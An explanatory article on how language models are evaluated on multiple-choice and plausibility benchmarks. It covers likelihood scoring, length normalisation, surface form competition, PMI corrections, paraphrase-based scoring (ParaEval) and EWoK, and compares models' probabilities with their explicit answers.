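# Can language models tell plausible continuations from correct answers?

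## What does a language model do when it answers a test question?

A language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, after which it can draft an essay, hold a conversation or answer exam questions. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many of the questions are multiple-choice because a computer can mark them easily.

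A model's test score can depend heavily on how its answers are obtained. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, ran the same questions through 22 models in two ways. They either compared the probabilities of the answer texts or had the models name the letter of the right answer. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most natural ending to a short description of events, the models averaged 70.8% by text and 34.4% by letter, while blind guessing would get 25%. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the models did better by letter, averaging 63.6% compared with 40.1% by text.

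The HellaSwag result fits the common claim that language models predict plausible text well but select correct answers poorly. The MMLU result fits it less easily. Knowing what the program computes helps explain what either number measures.

### From tokens to the probability of an answer

Separate software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Laubrock (2026) describes the remaining steps in *Represented but misread*. In each of several dozen layers, the model computes an internal state for every position in the sequence. The state at each position can depend on earlier positions but not later ones. To produce an answer, the model uses the last position's state after the final layer to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

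To write text, the program picks one token from that list, adds it to the passage and runs again. It can take the most probable token each time, which researchers call greedy decoding, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities.

The same machinery can also score a text that somebody else wrote. Call the prompt x and the answer y, and let y consist of the tokens y₁ to yₘ. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with everything before it in place:

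P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Products of many small numbers soon become unmanageably tiny, so researchers take logarithms and add:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

This sum is the log-likelihood of the answer. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text.

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and its tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra". The probabilities in this example are invented. The model gives "Can" a probability of 0.50 and gives "berra" a probability of 0.98 after "Can". The probability of "Canberra" is therefore 0.49, and its log-likelihood is −0.69 − 0.02 = −0.71. If "Sydney" is a single token with a probability of 0.30, its log-likelihood is −1.20, so "Canberra" has the higher score.

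*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how likelihood scoring works in practice. Evaluators attach each possible answer to the prompt, run the model, and add up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer, although the model writes nothing. Each extra token can only lower the total, so evaluators often correct for length or other distortions.

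Likelihood scoring needs access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial services hide, so a single benchmark can end up scoring different models in different ways. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of higher-level mathematics questions with three options each, ranks the options by log-likelihood for models whose parameters anyone can download. For closed models, it uses the text they generate.

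### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The meaning of a model's probabilities depends on how developers trained it. The Olmo 3 family, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), is a convenient example because its developers released every stage. Olmo 3 Base learned to predict text from up to 5.9 trillion tokens, most of them from web pages. As a base model, it continues a passage, and it answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. The team trained it further to make Olmo 3 Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, using example responses, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The same kinds of stages with different data produced Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer.

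Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that pretraining and reward-based training train a model toward different probabilities. Pretraining, which produces a base model, estimates a distribution. Given a passage, an ideal base model would assign each continuation the probability with which it follows that passage in the kind of text the model learned from. Reward-based training scores single answers, and the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best one, although developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model near its earlier distribution.

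They illustrate this with a coin biased towards heads. A base model that completes a sentence about the coin reproduces how people write about coins. A model that is meant to predict the next toss correctly should say heads every time. Neither model's probability of saying heads is the coin's actual chance of landing heads.

In a base model, the 0.49 for Canberra is likewise an estimate of how often text continues this way after such a prompt. It is not a degree of confidence that Canberra is the capital, though the two may well be correlated.

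A model's type also limits how one can test it. *Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday practical knowledge in more than 100 languages, scores base models by the probability they assign to each solution and asks instruction-tuned models to write their answer. A base model given an instruction may continue with similar text instead of answering.

### One question in five formats

Suppose the options for the Australian question are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The three wrong options are called distractors. An evaluator can ask a model the question in any of the following ways.

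| Format | What the model sees | What the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question only | The log-likelihood of "Canberra", "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth", each as a continuation |
| Labelled multiple-choice | The question and the four options, lettered A to D | The probability of each letter, or the letter the model writes |
| Hybrid | The question and the four options, without letters | The log-likelihood of each full answer text |
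| Verification | The question and one candidate, such as "Sydney" | The probability of "yes" against "no", or the verdict the model writes |
| Free-form answer | The question only | The text the model writes, compared with "Canberra" |

The cloze format is the closest to what a base model learned to do. *OLMES*, a proposed evaluation standard (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), reports that the format came into use with GPT-3, whose developers found that the model performed much better with it than with lettered options. The model scores each option without the others in its input, so it cannot compare them. Their order also cannot matter, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense as a continuation of the bare question, and its probability doesn't indicate whether the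 other options are wrong.

With lettered options the model can compare the four cities, but it must also connect its choice to a letter, which is a separate skill. Biderman and colleagues tested several base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that nearly all have four options. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, got 38.0% in the cloze format and 26.6% with letters, which is about what guessing would get. Mixtral-8x7B, a stronger model, got 56.7% in the cloze format and 81.3% with letters. GPT-NeoX-20B's cloze score shows that it knew some science, which its lettered score alone would not reveal.

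The hybrid format removes the letters but still shows the model all the alternatives, so the model can compare them without having to produce a symbol. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) includes it alongside the other two formats for this reason.

In verification, a model judges a single candidate answer instead of choosing among several. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) shows a model a question and a possible answer, then compares the probabilities of "(A)", which stands for "Plausible", and "(B)", which stands for "Not Plausible". The wording of the prompt matters because a model could reasonably choose (A) for Sydney, but should give a different verdict if asked whether the answer is correct.

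Free-form answers are closest to ordinary use, since people rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from, as Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024) observe in *Beyond Probabilities*. The difficulty is in grading them. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Canberra, not Sydney as many people think" are all correct, and no list can include every correct wording. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, have a second model compare the response with a reference answer, a method they call answer matching. They distinguish this from asking a second model to judge the response without a reference, which is again verification, but by another model.

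Scores in these formats are not directly comparable because random guessing reaches a different accuracy in each. This accuracy, called chance level, is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. It is 50% when the model judges whether a single candidate answer is correct, provided that half the candidates are correct. For free-form questions, it is practically zero.

Qian and colleagues compare several remedies, one of which rescales a score y by its chance level b, as (y − b) / (1 − b), so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. Applied to the MMLU averages of Lee and colleagues, this turns the models' 40.1% when scored by answer text into 0.20, and their 63.6% when scored by letter into 0.51.

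### Three questions inside one claim

Evidence has long supported the first half of the claim, that models predict text well. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), people played a game in which they read a passage, saw two candidate tokens and estimated how likely each was to be the real next one. The language models outperformed them. But there are several steps between predicting text and selecting an answer, and a model that predicts well can fail at any of them.

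If a language model's probabilities track plausibility, it should give more probability to "The archer released the arrow" than to "The archer released the interview". Hu and Levy (2023) used 395 such pairs of sentences in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. Truth doesn't affect this comparison, because the archer doesn't exist. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) reports that almost all the models tested could tell plausible sentences from implausible ones, though they were worse at adjusting the probability of a whole sentence to its context.

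Plausible text is often incorrect. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a natural sentence, but false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors, so every error they study is plausible by definition.

Asked three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, DeepSeek-V3 answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All are well-formed dates, but the correct one is in autumn. Arbitrary facts like birthdays have no pattern for a model to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that a base model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) objects that cloze scoring, too, can confuse how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as language. For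 example, a model could rank Sydney first merely because people write about Sydney so much.

A model that can generate a correct answer may not be able to select or verify it. It might write "Canberra" when asked an open question but choose the wrong option from a list. Hu and Levy studied a small version of this problem in grammar, using pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They checked whether a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and also showed it both sentences and asked which was better English. Across their tasks, comparing probabilities generally worked at least as well as asking. Their six models, from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, are now old.

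Laubrock's results from November 2026 show that models still encode information that their answers don't reflect. In all six base models and their post-trained versions, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, including negated statements. Yet several of the base models answered badly when asked, and post-training corrected those answers. When the models had to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers worse on average. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that the model lacks the information.

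The mismatch can also be the opposite of what the claim predicts. Chandak and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-V3 picks the right option from a list but gets the same question wrong without the list.

The word "reasoning" also causes confusion. People who say that models generate well but reason poorly often use "reason" to mean only selecting the right option, which may or may not require reasoning. The Australian question requires recall. One of the sample questions in Lee and colleagues, to solve 3x + 5 = 14, requires either two steps of arithmetic or checking each option in turn. Their HellaSwag example, about a man who has put bread in a toaster, mostly requires a sense of how such stories continue. Low accuracy on a mixture of these questions would be weak evidence of which ability was lacking.

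The scoring method can also prevent a model from reasoning in writing before it answers. When an evaluator reads the probabilities of the letters directly after "Answer:", the model can't write any intermediate steps first. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* scores open-weight models on mathematics problems without any written working. Scoring a model like Olmo 3 Think this way leaves out what distinguishes it from a base model, because its developers trained it to work through a problem in writing before answering.

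## Why can a correct answer get a low probability?

CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, includes the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options include "whirlpool bath", "puddle", "cup" and "coffee cup". People easily choose the bath because it's the only one big enough. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) use the question in *Surface Form Competition* to show how a language model can get it wrong even when it has the relevant knowledge. In the cloze format, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the model spreads its probability over every possible text. Much of the probability for the right idea goes to "bathtub" or "a bathtub", which aren't options, and very little goes to "whirlpool bath" because the phrase is rare.

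Raw log-likelihood depends on an answer's wording as well as its content. Long answers tend to score lower than short ones, and unusual phrases lower than common ones. If an answer has many synonyms, the probability is split among them. Any of these effects can make a model seem unable to select an answer that it would readily have written in other words.

### Longer answers score lower

Each extra token can only lower an answer's total probability, so a six-token answer usually ends up less probable than a two-token one. *LBR* (2026) examines the same problem in recommendation systems where a language model scores item titles. Short titles have an advantage, which could encourage providers to choose unnaturally short ones.

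The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the sum of the log probabilities with their average. For an answer y of m tokens after a prompt x:

average score = [log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)] / m

This average depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out that two models could give every text the same probability and still get different averages because one splits the answer into more tokens. EleutherAI, which maintains a widely used evaluation program, therefore divides by the number of bytes instead, which in plain English text is the number of characters.

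Averaging can also overcorrect. Suppose a model is asked which Australian city is famous for its opera house. In this invented example, it gives "Sydney", a single token, a probability of 0.40. It gives "Can" 0.20, and "berra" 0.98 after "Can". The log-likelihoods are −0.92 for "Sydney" and −1.63 for "Canberra", so "Sydney" correctly wins on raw score. But the average for "Canberra" is −0.81, which beats "Sydney". The token "berra" is almost certain after "Can" and adds no information about opera houses, but including it in the average halves the penalty for "Can".

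*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found a real case of this in a grammar test. After the early stages of training, singular verbs that took two tokens always had a higher average than their one-token plural forms. *LBR* attributes the failure of length normalisation in recommendation to the same flaw, which is that an average treats all tokens as equally informative. Very long texts have a further advantage. In the generated texts that *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) analysed, tokens became easier to predict as the text went on, with the average log probability rising by about 0.15 for every ten tokens beyond the twentieth.

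In *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, Oostermeijer (2026) found that raw scores tended to penalise long answers, while length-normalised scores frequently favoured them. Oostermeijer proposed "Bayesian accuracy", which computes the probability of each option using an explicit assumption about how likely answers of each length are. It needs no extra runs of the model and showed less length bias than either older score across the benchmarks tested.

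A model that is shown the options may have the opposite bias and favor longer answers, for reasons unrelated to adding up log probabilities. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) studied this in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, using models that take images as well as text. In one test, the models matched a photograph of a bird to one of four descriptions. GPT-4o's accuracy was 71.2% when all the descriptions were long, 45.2% when only the correct one was short, and 92.8% when only the correct one was long. Longer descriptions also contain more detail, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a length correction that suits the cloze format could worsen the bias when the model is shown the options.

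### Common phrases and competing synonyms

Even when two answers are the same length, the one with more common wording gets a higher probability, other things being equal. Tjuatja et al. (2025) found that length and word frequency affect the probabilities language models give to sentences but hardly affect people's judgements of whether those sentences are acceptable.

In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America and gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the evaluator writes "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability, even though both names refer to the same country. Generic replies such as "I don't know" also often get a high probability, whatever the question.

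Synonyms can lower a correct answer's probability because the probabilities of all possible answers can't add up to more than 1. A model might put half of its probability on answers that mean some kind of bath, nearly all of it on "bathtub" and "bath". If "whirlpool bath" gets only 0.0004 of that half, its probability is 0.5 × 0.0004 = 0.0002. "Puddle" would then score higher with a probability of just 0.001, although the model puts hundreds of times more probability on baths than on puddles. (These numbers are invented too.) Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, where a surface form is one way of wording an idea.

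Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a definition in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. For each option ℓ, let G(ℓ) be the set of all texts with the same meaning, including ℓ itself. The amount of competition on a question is the probability of all these texts minus the probability of the listed wordings:

competition = Σ [P(G(ℓ) | x) − P(ℓ | x)], summed over the options

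A score free of competition would rank the options by P(G(ℓ) | x). Evaluators can't compute this exactly because they can't list every way of saying "whirlpool bath", so they need a substitute.

### Comparing with a neutral prompt

Holtzman and colleagues propose asking how much the question raises the probability of each answer. They first measure the answer's probability after the question. Then they measure it after a short neutral prompt, which leads into an answer of the right kind but leaves the question out. For CommonsenseQA, the neutral prompt is "? the answer is:". The score is the ratio of the two probabilities or, equivalently, the difference between their logarithms:

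PMI score = log [P(y | x) / P(y | neutral prompt)] = log P(y | x) − log P(y | neutral prompt)

The full name is domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). The "domain" is the kind of text the neutral prompt sets up. Ordinary PMI would use the probability of the answer with no prompt, but the team found that these estimates varied wildly. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not learned to estimate the probability of a fragment with nothing before it, and many answers are extremely rare in web text.

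The invented numbers for the bath question now work out as follows:

| | "whirlpool bath" | "puddle" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the question | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Probability after the neutral prompt | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |
| Ratio | 200 | 2 |

Raw likelihood picks "puddle" because its probability is 0.001, compared with 0.0002 for "whirlpool bath". PMI picks "whirlpool bath" because the question makes that phrase 200 times more likely but only doubles the probability of "puddle".

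The ratio corrects for common phrases, and it should also help with synonyms because PMI is symmetric. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) / P(y) equals P(x | y) / P(x), and P(x), the probability of the question, is the same for every option. Ranking answers by how much the question raises their probability is therefore the same as ranking them by how likely they make the question. Every option is scored on the same text, the question, so different wordings of an answer no longer take probability from each other. The equality is exact when the probabilities are consistent, but it may hold only approximately for a real model.

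To test this, Holtzman and colleagues used COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One question is whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher probability. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the correct answer's log-likelihood from about −16 to about −20, although 3:30 is just as good a reason for closing. When the team instead put each cause first and scored the words "the bar closed" after it, the log-likelihood was about −12 for both times, which was higher than for "it was crowded".

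If competition were the main cause of raw scoring's errors, reversing all the questions in this way should raise its accuracy. Accuracy rose for four of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, stayed the same for one and fell for three. The largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, whereas PMI reached 89.2% on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original wording was more natural. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations of why PMI works.

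### The best correction depends on the questions

The main results of the 2021 study are dated because they concern GPT-3, but they show how much the scoring rule can matter. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3's largest version, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and saw no worked examples. As a check, the last column gives the accuracy of leaving out the question and picking the option with the highest probability after the neutral prompt. Guessing would get 20% on CommonsenseQA and about 25% on the others.

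| Benchmark | Raw | Length-normalised | PMI | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% | 10.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% | 16.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% | 22.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% | 36.2% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% | 43.5% |

On OpenBookQA, changing only the scoring raised GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2%, slightly better than guessing, to more than half. The 33.2% was therefore a very poor measure of what GPT-3 knew about elementary science. PMI gave or tied for the best result on 10 of the 16 test sets, but on HellaSwag it did worse than raw scoring and far worse than length normalisation.

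Holtzman and colleagues have a hypothesis about these exceptions. A language model wrote many of HellaSwag's wrong endings, which stay on topic but are odd in themselves. The probability of an ending on its own is therefore a useful clue, and PMI divides it out. ARC-Easy has many stock answers, such as the explanation that clouds form when ocean water evaporates and condenses. PMI lowers the score of a stock phrase because it is common, even when it is correct.

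The last column of the table fits this explanation. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, choosing the most likely text without seeing the question is better than guessing, so the correction removes useful information. On OpenBookQA the same strategy gets 10.6%, much worse than guessing, so the most common wording is usually wrong. PMI shifts the choice away from common wordings, which would help on such a benchmark even if the model made little use of the question. Some of the gain from 33.2% to 58.0% may therefore come from how people wrote the options.

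Length normalisation may work for a related reason. Tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent, so the number of tokens in a phrase may roughly indicate how rare it is. Dividing by length would then partly correct for frequency as well. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation, alongside the simpler one that models assign a little probability to irrelevant tokens at every step and these losses add up.

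Evaluators still choose the correction separately for each benchmark. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) divides by the number of characters for HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and MMLU, and uses PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. This matches the pattern in the 2021 results, but such choices can be arbitrary. EleutherAI notes that GPT-3's developers used a version of PMI on just three groups of tasks and gave no reason except that it improved performance. An evaluator who tries several scoring methods and reports the best result tends to overstate what the model can do.

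### When competition cannot be the reason

Better accuracy after a correction does not prove that synonyms caused the errors. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which competition could not possibly have changed the answer. Their test compares two quantities: the total probability of all texts that aren't options, and the gap between the two most probable options. Competition cannot matter when:

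1 − Σ P(ℓ | x) < P(top option | x) − P(second option | x)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", their combined probability with "puddle" would be only 0.45, still below that of "whirlpool bath". Failing the test is inconclusive. In the earlier example, where "whirlpool bath" had 0.0002 and "puddle" had 0.001, almost all the probability lies on other texts, so competition could have determined the result.

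The team applied the test to six models, all now old, and usually gave each model a few worked examples in the prompt. The results depended heavily on the prompt's format. With one worked example and only the question shown, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 passed the test on under 3% of MMLU questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters and the model had to give a letter, it passed on 88%. For the later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further, the same change raised the pass rate from about 4% to 100%.

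Moving nearly all the probability onto the options made some models less accurate, which suggests that competition wasn't their main obstacle. OPT 30B, a base model from Meta, put 1.6% of its probability on the listed answers of CommonsenseQA when it saw only the question, and it got 57.4% right. With lettered options, it put 97.3% on the letters and got 18.4% right, slightly worse than guessing, so it could predict that a letter came next but not which letter was correct. For text-davinci-003, the same change of format raised accuracy from 71.4% to 79.4%.

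In a further experiment with MMLU, showing models the answer options without the question raised the total probability on those options from practically zero to 67% on average, but raised accuracy by only 6 points. Adding the question then raised accuracy by about 12 points, with little effect on the total probability. This is because models mostly use the options to work out what form the answer should take, and rely more on the question to identify the correct one.

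PMI almost always helped when the models could not see the options, but it often hurt the stronger models when the options were visible. For text-davinci-003 on MMLU, again with one worked example, PMI raised accuracy from 47.5% to 51.9% in the cloze format and lowered it from 65.3% to 52.9% with lettered options. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend hiding the options from base models and correcting the scores. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend lettered options and no correction.

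They also point out that PMI introduces a new competition, in effect between questions that share an answer. An answer that fits many questions, such as "water", already has a high probability after a neutral prompt, so its ratio will be low even when it is correct.

None of this shows that competition is harmless in the cloze format, because the test could rarely rule it out there. Measuring how much wording matters in that format would require models that know the same things but learned them in different words.

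### Same knowledge, different wording

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), a team led from Meta, tried to build such models for *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* They trained one set on English web text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, in sizes of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The two languages had separate tokenizers with almost the same number of characters per token. The team also translated the Spanish text back into English and trained another small English model on it. This back-translated text had the same content as the original English but different phrasing.

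On the first trial with ARC-Easy, the small English model scored 71.6% by raw likelihood and the Spanish one 66.3%, a gap of 5.3 points. Length normalisation widened the gap to 5.9 points when the team divided by characters and to 8.0 when they divided by tokens. PMI narrowed it only to 4.4. When the models wrote their own answers, both scored about 33%.

This comparison somewhat overstates the problem. The models had five worked examples in their own language for the written answers but none for the likelihood test, where the Spanish questions also had the English labels "Question" and "Answer". When Janeiro and colleagues added five examples and matching labels to the likelihood test, the gap fell to 2.3 points, averaged over three training runs.

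Their remedy, ParaEval, gives every option several wordings. Claude Opus 4.6 answers the question in its own words and writes five paraphrases of each option. After the removal of duplicates, each option has up to six wordings, including the original. The option's score is the log-likelihood of its best wording:

score of option i = max over its wordings j of log P(wording j of option i | x)

The model's answer is the option with the highest score, so the distractors must be paraphrased too. Paraphrasing only the correct answers raised the small English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 72.3% to 79.9%, but part of that gain comes from giving the correct option more chances than the others to get the highest score.

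The table shows results for the models with 1 billion parameters. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the model trained on the original English text.

| Comparison | Standard scoring | ParaEval |
|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish, ARC-Easy | 72.3% and 70.0% | 70.5% and 70.2% |
| English and Spanish, MMLU | 33.5% and 30.9% | 34.4% and 33.9% |
| Original and back-translated English, ARC-Easy | 72.3% and 70.0% | 70.4% and 70.3% |
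| Original and back-translated English, HellaSwag | 44.5% and 40.1% | 41.5% and 42.7% |

Across all three sizes and four benchmarks, the gap between English and Spanish was at most 3.8 points under standard scoring and about half a point under ParaEval. The comparison within English is more convincing because differences between languages can't explain its result. In that comparison, a 4.4-point gap on HellaSwag under standard scoring became a gap of just over one point in the other direction under ParaEval.

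In one question about how to identify a mineral, the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", had a log-likelihood of −28.9, far below the −11.6 for weighing the mineral. The paraphrase "Streak test" scored −10.6, which made the correct answer the highest-scoring. In another question, the correct answer "They slow down" scored higher than "They speed up" under standard scoring. When the paraphrases "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases" were added, the wrong answer scored higher, at −8.1 against −8.2. The model had probably got that question right because of the wording.

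On ARC-Easy, ParaEval changed 102 of the small English model's answers from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. Covering more wordings can therefore reveal hidden knowledge, but it can also expose lucky guesses.

Janeiro and colleagues checked whether taking the maximum rewards options that happen to have a very short paraphrase, and found that the English model chose the shortest option about a third of the time under both methods. But when they combined ParaEval with normalisation by characters, a gap of 2.5 points between English and Spanish remained on ARC-Easy, down from 4.3. The near-perfect agreement in the table therefore depends partly on using raw likelihood.

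They also tried averaging the wordings' log-likelihoods, which left a gap of 4.8 points on ARC-Easy because one awkward paraphrase can lower an answer's score even when the model gives its other wordings a high probability. Summing the probabilities instead left a gap of only 0.6 points. This sum resembles Wiegreffe and colleagues' ideal score, but it covers six wordings instead of all possible ones.

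The argument assumes that models trained on the same content end up with the same knowledge, but a translation can lose information and training can go better in one language than in another. On TriviaQA, where models write short factual answers, the small English model still led by 4.4 points after the team added more accepted answers. When other language models graded the answers, all the TriviaQA gaps fell below 2 points, so incomplete answer lists explain much of the difference, though perhaps not all.

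ParaEval takes fairly little compute once the paraphrases exist. It roughly triples the amount of text to process, and for the 8-billion-parameter models the average evaluation time rose from 23 to 55 seconds on eight graphics processors. The quality of the paraphrases is a bigger worry. For example, "Streak test" names a procedure that the original option only describes. Fluent speakers rejected one English paraphrase, but they checked only 20 in each language.

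Janeiro and colleagues also tested four larger models, with 70 to 120 billion parameters, and found the same sensitivity to wording. Qwen2.5-72B scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU in English than in Spanish under standard scoring, but 4.1 points higher under ParaEval. For Llama-3.1-70B on ARC-Challenge, the gap shrank only from 7.3 to 6.3 points. Unlike the specially trained pairs, these models were not trained on the same material in both languages, so some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in ability in the two languages.

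## Can models tell plausible text from implausible text?

The answers to a benchmark question usually differ in length and wording, and both affect the probability a model gives each answer. Most of this problem can be avoided with a minimal pair, two texts that differ in one respect, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A model passes if it gives the more sensible text the higher probability, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

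Changing even one word can affect the comparison, since "award" and "battle" are not equally common. Some sentence pairs therefore use the same words in a different order, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

These tests concern how likely an event is in the world, which *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) distinguishes from how likely it is to appear in text. The two can differ because people seldom write down what everybody knows. For example, *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) points out that texts underreport that bananas are yellow. A model also can't simply transfer a judgement from a broad category to a narrow one, or from a narrow one to a broad one. It is plausible that a person gives birth but not that a man does, and plausible that a baby fits inside a shoebox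 but not that a person does.

### The same sentence in two contexts

EWoK is a benchmark made of pairs of pairs. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences, and each target makes sense in only one of the contexts:

| Context | "The piano is right of Ali." | "The piano is left of Ali." |
|---|---|---|
| The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left. | Plausible | Implausible |
| The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right. | Implausible | Plausible |

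Call the contexts C₁ and C₂ and the targets T₁ and T₂. For full marks, a model must satisfy both of these conditions:

P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

Each condition compares the probability of the same sentence in two contexts, so the sentence's length and rare words affect both probabilities equally. Holtzman and colleagues used the same idea when they scored "the bar closed" after different causes. A model also can't pass by memorising that one of the sentences is common, because each is plausible in one context and implausible in the other.

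Ivanova and colleagues wrote 880 templates in 11 areas of everyday knowledge and filled each with five sets of names and objects. A model that meets only one of the two conditions gets half a point, so random guessing would average 50%. They tested 20 models with up to 70 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. People averaged 95.1%. The best model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, got 80.1%, and GPT-2 XL, from 2019, got 65.5%.

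The models averaged 85.9% on social interactions but only 61.5% on spatial relations, where people got 95.8%. People also made mistakes, often accepting that a bakery north of Chao would be to the south once Chao turned around.

Details that should not matter affected the models' scores. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored between 69.6% and 77.1% depending on the names and objects used. The models also tended to do better on the areas and versions where a much simpler program did better. That program only compares the meanings of words in the context and the target. People's scores didn't follow that pattern, so some of the models' success may come from associations between words, without much understanding of the situation.

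### Asking for a rating or a choice

Ivanova and colleagues also prompted the models directly, in two ways. In the rating test, a model reads a context and a target and rates from 1 to 5 how much sense they make together. In the choice test, it reads both contexts and one target and answers "1" or "2" to indicate which context fits better. Comparing probabilities gave the highest accuracy for nearly every model.

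Many models gave everything the same rating and still scored 50%, because a tie counted as half a point. When the team counted ties as wrong, Llama 3 70B scored 59% on the rating test and MPT-7B scored 2%.

The researchers had first compared the three measures on a smaller set of 175 items about social relations, in *Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments*. The question in one item is whether "Aalok and Ben are friends" goes better with "Aalok likes Ben" or "Aalok hates Ben". The models were GPT-2 XL and four versions from MosaicML's MPT family.

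| Model | Probability | Rating | Explicit choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 72% | 50% | 53% |
| MPT-7B | 79% | 50% | 49% |
| MPT-7B-chat | 82% | 51% | 50% |
| MPT-30B | 82% | 51% | 49% |
| MPT-30B-chat | 83% | 64% | 51% |

MPT-7B's 79% when scored by probability shows that it can tell friends from enemies. Its explicit choices scored 49% because it chose the first context in 346 of 350 judgements, whatever the contexts were.

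People gave the same verdict in the rating and choice tests 96% of the time. For the models, the two tests agreed between 54% and 83% of the time. The highest figure, for MPT-7B, is misleading because its two tests agreed mainly by both favouring the first context, which its ratings did in 290 of the 350 cases.

People and models received the same instructions, which makes the comparison fair in one sense. But the researchers acknowledge that careful rewording would probably improve the models' answers a great deal. Their results show that these questions were a poor way to find out what the models knew.

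*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* supports this with four questions and three 7-billion-parameter models, in base and instruction-tuned versions. By probability, Falcon and MPT scored between 71% and 79% on pairs like the nanny and the boy, and above 90% on easier pairs, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher. Yet when asked any of the four questions, both models performed at chance level.

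Mistral, the third model, was an exception. Its base version got 82% on the nanny pairs by probability and 63% when it had to choose the more plausible of two numbered sentences. The instruction-tuned version got 73% by probability and 84% by choice, but only 61% when it had to rate the sentences from 1 to 7. Asking a model could thus work better than comparing probabilities, but this depended on the model and the question.

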